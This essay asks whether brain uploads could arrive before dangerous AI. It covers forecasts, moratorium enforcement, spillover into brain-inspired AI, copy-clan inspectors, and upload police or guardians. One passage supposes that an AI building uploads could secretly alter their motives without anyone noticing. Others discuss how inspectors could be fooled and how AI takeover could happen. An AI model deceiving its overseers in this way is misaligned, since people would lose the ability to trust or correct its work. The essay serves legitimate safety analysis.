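Compression makes storage less of a problem. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of storage worldwide in 2025. Existing methods can compress such images up to 128-fold without making the tracing less accurate, and at that rate they would take up about 16 to 22 exabytes. The largest data centres already hold several exabytes each.

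Expansion microscopy, a cheaper kind of scanning, may replace electron microscopy. Technicians embed brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue so that details once too small for an ordinary light microscope become visible. They can also label molecules that don't show up under electron microscopes. In 2025, one team used the method to map about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which took 6.5 hours to image. At that speed, a single microscope would need several hundred years to image a mouse brain, but the microscopes are relatively cheap and faster ones are possible.

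Even with the money, some of the work has to happen in order. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in human ones. If the mouse scan started today and took four years, and a ten-year human scan followed immediately, the images would be ready in 2040. That schedule includes no time to build 30,000 microscopes, make the mouse emulation work or turn the human images into an emulated person.

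### Comparing the forecasts

One forecast gives whole brain emulation a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2064. Writers credit it to different people, so it is hard to know its assumptions about funding or help from AI. The date is still a useful round figure, about 25 years later than the hurried schedule above. The extra time seems reasonable given that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

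Forecasts made in 2026 for AI vary much more. In July, Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century: 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction.

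| Forecast for AI | Date | Years before 2064 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 | 36 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2032 | 32 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | 17 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 14 |

Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. The institute asked about an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A dangerous AI might not need to be that versatile. An AI that was superb at AI research and hacking but mediocre at law could start an intelligence explosion long before it met that definition. So the later dates don't guarantee safety until then.

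The last column also understates the delay that the plan requires. Postponing AI's median date to 2064 would give uploads only about an even chance of arriving first. They would then need time to do something useful. If A is the year when dangerous AI would otherwise arrive, U the year of the first upload and w the number of calendar years the uploads need for their work, the delay has to be at least

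U + w − A.

With U = 2064, A = 2032 and an invented five years for w, that is 37 years.

Nobody prominent in the AI industry is asking for anything like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress to gain an "extra year or two", not to wait for uploads. Two years may be valuable for other kinds of safety work, but they would make little difference to brain emulation. A project led by the Allen Institute in Seattle has five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole.

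### Does a moratorium have to come first?

If these dates are roughly right, anyone who wants uploads first has to stop or greatly slow AI without the uploads' help. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. People who combine such a halt with the upload plan want the halt first, then to use the time to develop uploading.

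The difficulty is enforcement. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A single well-funded group can speed up a technology it likes. Slowing down a dangerous one usually takes a majority, and halting it tends to require everybody. A majority is enough only while a lone defector can't cause a global catastrophe. If one hidden laboratory could build a dangerous AI, an agreement among all the others would fail the first time somebody cheated.

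A 30-year moratorium would also become harder to keep. Unless the agreement also covered computers, they would keep improving and make cheating easier. The governments that signed it would change many times. Inspectors would have to distinguish banned AI research from the image-tracing software that brain mapping depends on, and from attempts to build AI from the brain data.

Governments that could enforce such a moratorium would already have dealt with the immediate danger, which raises the question of what uploading would add. Its supporters can answer that a ban has to hold forever unless something makes it safe to lift, and uploads might. But researchers might instead use the time to find out how to make AI safe without uploads, or to genetically engineer the "supergeniuses" that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, who would need perhaps 25 years to grow up and learn their subject. Uploading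 would have to be a better use of a 30-year moratorium than these alternatives.

Supporters could also try to shorten the wait by funding brain emulation, a field so small that a large increase in money might bring uploading forward considerably. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, moving uploading from 2064 to 2045 (an invented figure) would shrink the gap from 32 years to 13. Speeding up uploading needs less agreement than any other part of the plan. Yudkowsky thought that people who hoped for enhanced humans would probably have to work hard to speed up the technology, and he said it would be difficult to persuade him to slow his own AI work in the meantime.

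### Could AI deliver uploading?

AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 (in 2025 dollars) in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Part of the drop came from faster microscopes, but software that traces neurons automatically also saved a great deal of human labour.

A superhuman AI might quickly finish developing the technology for uploading. If that AI were safe, people could have themselves uploaded for other reasons, such as living longer, but it would be too late for uploading to serve as a precaution. If the AI were dangerous, it would have no reason to upload anybody for our benefit.

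An AI might be good enough to transform neuroscience but not yet able to overpower humanity. How much it could help depends on which work it speeds up. Suppose 38 years of work remain, half of it analysis on computers and half in laboratories and factories. If AI made the analysis ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the total would fall only to about 21 years, and uploads would arrive around 2047. Technicians would still have to slice tissue, build microscopes and wait for experiments on living animals.

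Now suppose that by 2030 AI could speed up all of the work tenfold, including the laboratory work. The remaining 34 years of work would take 3.4 years, and the first upload would appear in 2033, less than a year after Metaculus's date for the first general AI system. A pause of a year or two at the right moment might then be enough for uploading to come first. The numbers are invented, but they show why the timing of a pause could matter as much as its length. With an AI that powerful, a two-year pause might allow twenty years' worth of progress towards uploading, while the same pause in 2026 would allow very little.

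An AI that can accelerate neuroscience tenfold can probably accelerate AI research at least as much, because AI research needs fewer laboratories and no animals. For this version of the plan to work, the AI's owners would have to keep using it to study brains instead of to develop its successors, even when the commercial and military rewards for developing them were greatest.

They would also have to trust its work. No human team could check 86 billion neurons by hand, and without a standard test of faithfulness, an AI could deliberately alter an upload's motives without anyone noticing. People would be relying on uploads for protection from untrustworthy AI, even though an AI that might itself be untrustworthy had built them. Researchers could reduce this risk by first developing good tests on worms, flies and mice, whose brains are small enough for people to check the results themselves.

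## Would research on uploading produce brain-inspired AI first?

Research on uploading could increase the danger from AI if somebody uses half-finished results to build a brain-inspired AI. Such an AI might be ready before an upload because it needs only some of the parts that make brains capable, while a copy of a person needs nearly everything that matters in a brain. This is the spillover objection, and many of the people who raise it would like uploads to come first.

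Salamon names three inputs to uploading: hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience that lets researchers interpret the images. All three also speed up brain-inspired AI. She thinks computational neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck, and more research funding could help there, whereas the pace of hardware progress is hard to change. But an account of how neurons compute is also what designers of brain-inspired AI would most want.

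*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority thought uploading would be a safer route to AGI. Yudkowsky later described workshops held after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where everyone wished that uploads could come first. They trusted accurate uploads well enough, but couldn't see how to develop them without producing a dangerous brain-inspired AI along the way.

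### Neither a person nor a clean design

Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI less safe than either de novo AI or uploads. Eth agrees, so he puts it at the bottom of his J-shaped curve. Brain-inspired AI could lack both the orderly design possible in a de novo AI and the compassion of an upload.

Suppose engineers worked out how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns new things, but not how deeper circuits produce loneliness or affection. They could build an AI that learned as well as a person but had none of the feelings that restrain most people.

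Such an AI would probably also be easier to build than an upload. Eth points out that when its engineers don't understand a part of the brain, they can write their own algorithm to do the same job.

Mineault and colleagues want to copy features of the brain that might make AI safer, such as its reliable perception and capacity for cooperation. An AI that copied these successfully might be safer than one built from scratch. But a company in a hurry would have more reason to copy the features that speed up learning than the ones that lead people to act morally.

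### Training AI on brain data

Developers might be able to use brain data without understanding the brain. In 2020, a forum commenter suggested that they could train an AI to imitate such data, much as they train language models to imitate text.

Long before anybody scans a whole human brain, researchers will have scanned small pieces of many brains and recorded their activity. Those data will contain much information about how brains represent the world. A developer could train an artificial neural network to reproduce the recorded patterns. If this worked, the network would then need less training on ordinary tasks. It could arrive years or decades before the first upload, and because it wouldn't be a copy of anyone, it would lack the safety that people expect from uploading somebody they trust. The reply challenges doubters to explain what else people would do with such expensive data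 while scanning progressed from insect-sized pieces to a complete human brain.

Some researchers already want to train AI on brain data to make it safer. Mineault and colleagues discuss a proposal to fine-tune AI systems (train them further after their initial training) on this data. They hope this would help the systems learn from a few examples and cope with unfamiliar situations. Both improvements would also make an AI more capable, so a safety project of this kind could cause the spillover that people worry about.

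The evidence for this argument is thin. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals in their roadmap as embryonic. The 2020 reply cited a system that reconstructed images from people's brain activity. That shows the recordings contain usable information, but not that they would improve an AI that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. If the writing already contains most of what the recordings could add, they will improve the AI only slightly.

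### The case that emulation research is harmful by default

A recent online post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, gives the objection at length. Its author would welcome a true upload, who might enhance themselves and then find a way to stop AI from killing everyone. But the author thinks that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be "quite bad", and that a project that makes much progress will most likely end up in that range.

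The post calls the intermediate products partial brain emulations. The term covers anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, as well as the tools for making it. A very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, even though it couldn't think or speak.

Partial emulations will work long before complete ones because some parts of the problem are far harder than others. Researchers can reach the surface of the brain more easily than its depths, and measure changes that last milliseconds more easily than changes that last days.

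The early pieces are also more likely to be useful than humane. Engineers can easily test whether a change has made a model better at a task, but testing whether it has made the model more like a decent person is much harder. This matters most when they use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. Two fruit-fly models from 2024 already had some of their parameters set this way, one by training on the fly's behaviour and the other by training on performance at a task. The post suggests that a model of a human brain built this way might behave like the volunteer for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because its way of learning would come from the training and not from human neurons.

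AI developers would then take whatever they could use from uploading research. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect brain data to help discover "the core algorithm". Cheaper and more accurate ways of studying brains would help a company like that, whether or not their inventors approved.

The author considers several ways to keep uploading research from producing brain-inspired AI first. A single large project could keep its partial results secret, but the secrecy would have to last many years, and methods tend to spread as staff change jobs. Engineers could try to copy a brain without understanding it. The author doubts that this would work, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex. Researchers could also model only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out learning. This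 would give AI developers less to borrow, but the upload couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories, so it might be no more useful than a modern chatbot.

The author is not a neuroscientist and says these opinions are mostly recent. The author also accepts that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, and is concerned instead with research that deliberately aims at uploading.

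### Would the spillover make any difference?

One commenter on the post thinks the problem is mostly moot, because AI companies are improving their systems well without brain research. The commenter argues that the companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban AI research, and that under a ban they couldn't use the findings of brain research.

The author replies that a ban would be hardest to enforce against new ideas that need little computing power, and that research on uploading, which would in effect be AI research, could produce such ideas.

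If this reply is right, the spillover from uploading research to AI would be most dangerous in the circumstances where the upload plan has the best chance of working. If uploads are decades away, they can come first only if something holds AI back for a long time. A discovery about the cortex may make little difference to AI companies while they are advancing quickly, but during a 30-year moratorium it could be what a secret laboratory still needed to build AI.

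The author also argues that the plan assumes an upload can do something AI can't, such as quickly increase its own intelligence. The project will put much of that ability into a computer before it finishes, and AI developers could get hold of it there. This argument is weaker if people want uploads mainly because they can trust them. An upload no smarter than the available AI might still be useful as a safety researcher, if anyone could afford to run it. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that each upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so a team of 1,000 would cost at least $20 million an hour.

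The commenter would start with flies and mice, and claims that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The author worries that other people could enlarge the mouse's cortex many times over and train the result. The commenter doubts that this would teach anyone much, since researchers can already inspect every activation in today's AI systems and still have no theory of intelligence. That is somewhat reassuring about leaked ideas, but less so about leaked software, because developers can train a network without understanding it.

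### Mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, defends one part of the research, connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring), which he thinks would reveal more about human motivation than about how brains learn. In the comments, he agrees that a project to build human uploads would probably be harmful, but argues that people should judge each kind of brain research by what it would let others do.

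Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. Thousands of studies have already examined small pieces of it, so AI developers would learn little more from a wiring map of the whole brain. Human drives come from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons with particular jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate they will need centuries to finish, and the map would help them choose which groups to study first.

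Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They say existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, which could offer clues about how to give an AI better goals. If they and Byrnes are right, brain research could make brain-inspired AI less worrying, because developers could copy the circuits for compassion as well as those for learning.

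However, a map made for uploading must include the cortex. The post's author is also suspicious of anyone who accepts a little AI progress in exchange for a lot of safety, because people have made that bargain before with bad results. Byrnes thinks the safety gain required in return should be "high but not infinite". In his essay, he hopes researchers will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner.

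The disagreement is partly about how soon AGI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, so speeding it up even slightly could waste valuable time. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is over 20 years away below 50 percent. He wants to develop the mapping methods now, because a basic human wiring map might not exist until 2040 or 2050 even if that work starts now.

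### Scanning before modelling

A possible compromise is to fund only the parts of uploading that AI developers can't use. One proposal is to improve brain scanners but not models of neurons. An upload needs both a scan and a neuron model. The 2026 memo compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are the numbers the network learns during training. A neuron model supplies the rules for using and changing the weights. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of real neurons, so a wiring diagram might be of little use to AI developers working with artificial ones.

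This order could also shorten the most dangerous period. If researchers had already finished scanning the volunteers when they worked out the last rules, the first uploads could follow much sooner, leaving less time for anyone to build an AI from the rules alone.

But Salamon identifies computational neuroscience as the bottleneck, so the proposal withholds money from the work that probably needs it most. It also has to exclude recordings of living brains, because a developer could train an AI to imitate them. The person who suggested it hadn't considered this, but agreed when the 2020 reply pointed it out.

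Costs may also favour the wrong order. According to the memo, the hardest part of a neuron model is the set of rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Finding those rules would cost about $100 million if a million laboratory measurements were enough, but $5 billion to $10 billion if researchers needed a hundred million. Scanning one human brain with an optimised form of expansion microscopy would cost about $4 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements the rules will take, but if they turn out to be cheaper than the scan, somebody will probably find them before anyone scans a whole human brain.

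A brain also learns by these rules, so AI developers would have good reason to want them. According to the memo, most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so researchers would mostly need to find the rules only once. If they published the rules, every AI laboratory would have them. Funding only scanners delays this, but the delay helps only if people use it to agree on who may develop the neuron models and how to keep them secure.

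### Eth's nanoscale probes

Eth would fund the development of probes small enough to observe what happens inside the synapses of living neurons, with many probes working in the brain at once. No existing method can do this. He argues that much of the brain's computation happens inside cells, and that neurons also communicate through about 200 less common signalling chemicals. He therefore thinks an upload would probably require nanoscale probes, while a brain-inspired AI would be less likely to need them.

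If Eth is right, neuroscience that advances without the probes will favour brain-inspired AI. He would speed up development of the probes instead of trying to slow down neuroscience, partly because few people work on them, so each additional researcher could make a larger difference.

He concedes that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI, which might then overtake de novo AI. But he argues that uploads and brain-inspired AI depend on similar research and will probably be ready at about the same time, whereas de novo AI could arrive much earlier or later. A few years' advantage is therefore more likely to change the result of the race between uploads and brain-inspired AI than of a race against de novo AI.

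Suppose, using invented dates, that brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2060, uploads in 2063 and de novo AI in 2075. If the probes bring uploads forward by eight years and brain-inspired AI by four, uploads arrive in 2055, a year before brain-inspired AI. But if uploads would otherwise have taken until 2080, the probes bring them forward only to 2072, and brain-inspired AI still comes first, four years sooner than it would have without the probes. The post about harmful research gives good reasons to expect a gap this long between brain-inspired AI and uploads. If de novo AI arrives in 2035, it comes first with or without the probes.

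Eth's claim that uploading needs the probes is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, so dead tissue can reveal at least part of how a living brain works. But strength is only one property of a synapse, and it is little help in predicting how the synapse will change as the animal learns. Probes might reveal that, but they would then also be collecting the information most useful for building a brain-inspired AI.

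### A break-even sum

One person who replied to Yudkowsky's account of the workshops wanted the risk of emulation research compared with the small chance of making de novo AI safe in time. The comparison is easy to set up, but every number in it has to be a guess.

Let the chance of a good outcome be 50 percent if uploads come first, 20 percent if de novo AI does and 10 percent if brain-inspired AI does. Now suppose a research programme takes some probability away from de novo AI coming first. It moves x percentage points to uploads and y points to brain-inspired AI. Each point moved to uploads adds 0.3 points to the overall chance of a good outcome, and each point moved to brain-inspired AI subtracts 0.1. The programme helps only if

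0.3x − 0.1y > 0, or y < 3x.

A programme that moved two percentage points of probability to uploads could move up to six to brain-inspired AI before it did more harm than good. This limit depends heavily on how dangerous de novo AI is. Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if de novo AI came first. With that figure, and the chances for uploads and brain-inspired AI unchanged, the shift to brain-inspired AI could be up to nine times the shift to uploads. If the chance for de novo AI were 30 percent, the shift to brain-inspired AI would have to be smaller than the shift to uploads. People who expect de novo AI to go badly therefore have less reason to worry about the spillover, because brain-inspired AI can't be much worse.

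The sum also treats x and y as arriving together, but the spillover comes early and the uploads come only if the project succeeds. Suppose a finished project would move ten points to uploads, while its partial results would move six points to brain-inspired AI whether or not it finished. The project would then need more than a 20 percent chance of finishing to do more good than harm.

The most important factor left out so far is that the research could make AI of either kind arrive earlier. If each lost year of preparation reduced the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, a programme with x = 2 and y = 3 would gain 0.3 points from the change in order, but would lose all of that if it brought AI forward by about four months. Participants in the 2011 workshop treated timing as the main tiebreaker. They thought work on uploading would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner,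 and their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate that work.

The research could also change how likely each technology is to go well, which was held fixed in the earlier calculation. Suppose de novo AI has an 80 percent chance of coming first, and a better understanding of human drives raises its chance of going well from 20 to 21 percent. That adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome, more than the 0.3 that the programme gained by making uploads more likely to come first. On those numbers, mapping the brain's drives could be worth funding even if it never led to an upload.

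## Could a community of uploads avoid a race to build AI?

Uploads could avoid a race if one careful group had a long lead, or if rival groups could check that nobody was secretly building an AI. But a single group that built one anyway might cause a catastrophe, and fast uploads would experience so many years that even a rare lapse would become likely. The most dependable remedy is very thorough policing, which could turn into tyranny.

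### Spending a head start on safety

Salamon argues that uploading could relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety, because uploads running faster than humans could do much more work before a rival caught up. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the first country to upload people had a similar lead, and enough computers to run them at 1,000 times human speed, its uploads would have 4,000 subjective years for safety work before a rival had any uploads, or 400 years at 100 times human speed.

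She also suggests that uploads might use the time well. They could live indefinitely, so they may think further ahead, and they will already have seen one radical technology arrive, so they may take the next one seriously. This is a guess about psychology, and one could guess the opposite, because people who volunteer to have their brains sliced may be unusually comfortable with risk.

Four thousand subjective years may also be worth much less than four thousand years of ordinary work. *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft by Turchin, estimates that running an upload 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by a factor of about log(1000), which is 3 or roughly 7 depending on the base. A four-year lead would then be worth 12 to 28 years of ordinary work, and even 12 would be valuable. The formula is speculative, but some discount seems right, because uploads would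 still have to wait for experiments and for computers that seemed slow to them.

The leaders would not know exactly how long they had. If their spies thought a rival was between one and four years behind, the leaders could safely count on only one year. The rival would have spies too. The first Soviet nuclear bomb closely followed an American design that spies had stolen, and anyone who stole an upload would get a trained researcher as well as the plans.

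A large speed advantage could also make conflict more likely. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson likewise expects a delayed transition to be more sudden and warns that sudden transitions risk military instability. If fast computers gave the leader thousands of subjective years, everyone else would have reason to panic. A rival that understood what a four-year lead was worth might try to steal the uploads or destroy their computers in the first week. A long moratorium on AI would increase this danger if computers kept improving during the wait for uploading.

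### Copy clans as inspectors

A leader with thousands of subjective years available has to be able to trust its own people throughout that time. Shulman thinks this would be easier with copy clans, which are groups of copies made from one saved state. The copies begin with the same motives and loyalties, so examiners can test some exhaustively and employ others. Copies would normally become less alike as their experiences differed. To prevent that, clan members could consent to being deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies from the saved state.

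Many people would refuse such a deal, but a project would need only a few willing people, since it could copy them. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks people would survive the machine might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

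Shulman also proposes using these resets for treaty inspection. Two states that distrust each other might agree to ban dangerous research, but neither would want to admit inspectors who could also collect military secrets. He suggests a joint team of copies from each side's clan. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and they examine the incoming sights and sounds together. Each member can independently alert the world to a violation. Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide coded information in them. The team regularly returns to its saved state, so its members forget whatever else they saw.

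This would be a real advance in arms control, because human inspectors can't forget on request. But it would still depend on the computers being trustworthy. A host government that had secretly altered the hardware might show the inspectors a false picture of an empty laboratory, leading them to report no violations.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would achieve so much. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Successful organisations usually get strong loyalty from a team or a firm but much less from a whole nation, and finding and removing differences in values across a huge group of copies might take a lot of resources. Resets would also slow innovation, because copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge. Hanson expects property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the benefits with fewer resources. For example,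 an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

These objections matter less for inspectors than for researchers. An inspector can do the same short job from the same saved state every time, but a researcher who forgot each week's work would make no progress. Resets therefore could not ensure the loyalty of the uploads who spent 4,000 years on AI safety. Contracts have a different weakness, because they rely on courts to punish anyone who breaks them, and no court could award damages after a dangerous AI had taken over.

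Loyalty within a clan also wouldn't stop clans from racing each other. Salamon warns that a single clan could take over economically or by hacking, and might then use its power to invent an AI.

### When one defector is enough

How much cooperation uploads need depends on what a defector could do. One actor could use a head start to build a safe AI, which would be enough if that AI could then protect the world from later AIs. An agreement to go slowly is harder, because Yudkowsky's point about moratoriums applies to uploads too, and a majority is enough only if no single defector could cause a global catastrophe.

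Yudkowsky argues against a plan to build AIs that choose not to grow beyond a fixed level of ability. He thinks such AIs make no difference unless they can defeat AIs without that limit or prevent anyone from creating them. He compares a world where one defector is enough to cause disaster to dealing cards from a deck, where whoever keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs, however many harmless cards come first. Likewise, a thousand decent uploads who choose to stay near human level offer no protection from a dangerous AI unless they can defeat it or prevent anyone from creating it.

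The defector could also mean well. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* describes situations in which several well-meaning people can each do something harmful without realising that it is harmful. The more of them decide independently, the more likely it is that someone will go ahead. One of its examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

Suppose 50 groups of uploads examine the same dangerous AI design, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. (All the probabilities in this section are invented.) The chance that at least one group makes the mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. If any group may build the AI on its own judgement, that is the chance that somebody builds it. If a majority of the groups must approve the design first, the chance that they wrongly approve it is negligible. But if all 50 groups consist of copies of one person,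 they will probably make the same mistake, and voting will do little to reduce the risk.

Long subjective lives add to the danger. Let p be the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI in any one subjective year. If p stays constant, the chance that it happens within T subjective years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Chance per subjective year | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 4,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
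| 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 1% | 3.9% |

If the uploads ran at 1,000 times human speed, a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in each subjective year would give biological humans a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in the first calendar year. Keeping the total below 5 percent for all 4,000 years would require a chance of about 0.0013 percent per subjective year, or one in 78,000. If there were 1,000 uploads and any of them could build the AI alone, each one's chance of doing so would have to be below one in 78 million per subjective year, and no psychological test could establish that anybody is that reliable.

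However, p is unlikely to stay constant. It might fall if uploads who survived the early years built better safeguards. If p started at 0.1 percent and halved every 35 subjective years, the total risk would stay just under 5 percent however long they lived. If it halved only once a century, the total would be about 13 percent. But p could also rise, because AI gets easier to build as research advances.

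Most of the danger in the hopeful case comes at the start, and 35 subjective years would take less than 13 calendar days, which is too short for a human parliament to debate what to do. Salamon points out that people could build safety infrastructure in advance. They would need to, with inspectors, voting rules and secure computers ready before anyone switched on the first fast upload.

The uploads could also run more slowly. At ten times human speed, a four-year lead would contain only 40 subjective years, and a constant risk of 0.1 percent per subjective year would add up to less than 4 percent. But the uploads would get far less done, so the choice of speed depends partly on whether extra thinking helps safety more than it helps people build AI.

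### Rivals and first strikes

Careful uploads in one country can't lower the risk much if another country is careless. Shulman expects an emulation economy to double in size in perhaps weeks. If one country's economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. A neighbour that had restricted copying for safety could fall too far behind in money and weapons to catch up. It would be under great pressure to abandon its restrictions, and if it didn't, the less careful country might impose its own rules.

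Clans that accept deletion might also be more willing to start a war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by attacking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people on the attacking side would each face a 90 percent chance of dying. A clan that thinks of its members as replaceable would see the losses as no worse than its routine deletions, because it could make new copies after the war on computers built with what it had captured.

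Hanson saw no clear military implications in uploading beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. Soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, but he regarded that as another form of cheap labour. Having such soldiers doesn't determine whether attack is easier than defence, which matters more. Shulman's example depends on attack being easier, because he assumes that the first strike destroys the other side completely. A victim with hidden backups could return, which would make attacking much less tempting.

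Still, uploads may have few places to hide in the early years. A group of them would occupy a large data centre that anyone could find. If a missile took half an hour to arrive, uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would have about three subjective weeks to think, but they couldn't move the data centre in time.

### Stolen uploads

Backups protect uploads from missiles, but each additional site gives thieves another place to steal a copy. If each site that holds a complete copy of the project has an independent 1 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft over a four-year lead is about 4 percent with one site and 55 percent with 20.

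Hanson writes that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illegal copies, tortured into working as slaves in hidden places. He suggests that nervous uploads might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in.

A safety project's worst loss might be the theft of an uploaded researcher who understood AI and had refused to build it. The thief could use the same resets that examiners use to test an upload's honesty. If a threat failed, the thief could restore the researcher to the moment before it and try a bribe, then a lie, until the researcher agreed to build AI.

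A thief also needs somewhere to run the upload. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but they expect it to be more destabilising for world politics if processing time is easy to steal. Sotala roughly estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers. He assumes that the mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, that it can break into no more machines than the best criminals of 2012 could, and that each machine is a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer was then.

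That estimate suits an efficient AI better than an upload. Running a person at normal speed probably takes at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, 100,000 times Sotala's figure. All those hacked computers would therefore run one upload at about an eighth of normal speed, even if they could share the work perfectly. For the first uploads, the main threat of theft comes from governments and companies with their own enormous data centres. This gives some protection, since there are few of them and inspectors know where their buildings are, but the protection will weaken as computers improve.

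### Uploads as police

Biological humans could not police fast uploads by themselves. While an inspector slept for eight hours, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would have almost a year to work unobserved. Police would have to think at similar speeds, so many of them would probably be uploads too.

Turchin proposes making an upload the guardian of the world. He adapts the idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who imagined an "AI Nanny" that would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous superintelligence. Goertzel's nanny would be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, which raises the problem of controlling it. Turchin would instead use an upload of roughly human intelligence, running fast or in many copies. It would act as the operating system for most of the world's computers and use them to find and stop anyone building a superintelligence.

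The project would select someone trained in science and moral philosophy who was willing to be copied many times. After testing, this person would give up their biological life to become the first upload. Other software would record the upload's thoughts, regulate its emotions, look for mental illness and block unauthorised copying. Turchin would prefer a council of different minds to a single guardian.

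He acknowledges that people abuse power and that an upload might come to feel like a prisoner or a slave. He knows of no suitable candidate, and suspects that anyone who looked ideal might be a psychopath. He adds that no one knows how to introduce a global guardian without starting a war. He thinks a government agency such as the US National Security Agency, using specialised AI, is more likely to gain this kind of control because uploading is so far behind other technologies.

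Such an agency could enforce an AI moratorium without any uploads. Upload police would be most useful later, when there were other uploads to watch.

In Shulman's version, a clan of copies made from a few trusted saved states would staff the police, army and civil service, and resets would keep their loyalties from drifting. One copy might even watch each resident. At the 2026 memo's lowest estimate of $20,000 an hour for each upload, a watcher for each of eight billion people would cost $160 trillion an hour, so early police would have to concentrate on the data centres and the few people able to build an AI.

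Police of this kind would let a ban on dangerous AI work without everyone obeying it, as long as most people supported the ban and the police found each violator in time. Police powerful enough to do this everywhere would belong to a singleton, though not necessarily to a dictatorship. In a forum discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one participant notes that even a monopolies commission would count as a singleton if it could overcome any local challenge to its authority.

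### Tyranny or a race

A singleton could halt AI research for as many subjective years as safety required. Shulman says it could use the same powers to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A tyranny of uploads might lack some weaknesses of ordinary tyrannies, where dictators grow old and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An upload ruler need never die, and one who controlled the saved states could delete any soldier who began to have doubts and restore a saved copy who had none.

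The resets would also preserve honest mistakes. If the founders were wrong about something important, their police would still be enforcing that mistake thousands of years later. Any system that kept police from changing their minds would have to let somebody else change the rules to correct such mistakes.

Whether to accept this risk depends on how bad the race would otherwise be. Let r be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, s the chance that a dangerous AI appears despite a decent singleton, and t the chance that the singleton becomes a tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as an AI catastrophe, the singleton is the better choice when

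t + (1 − t)s < r.

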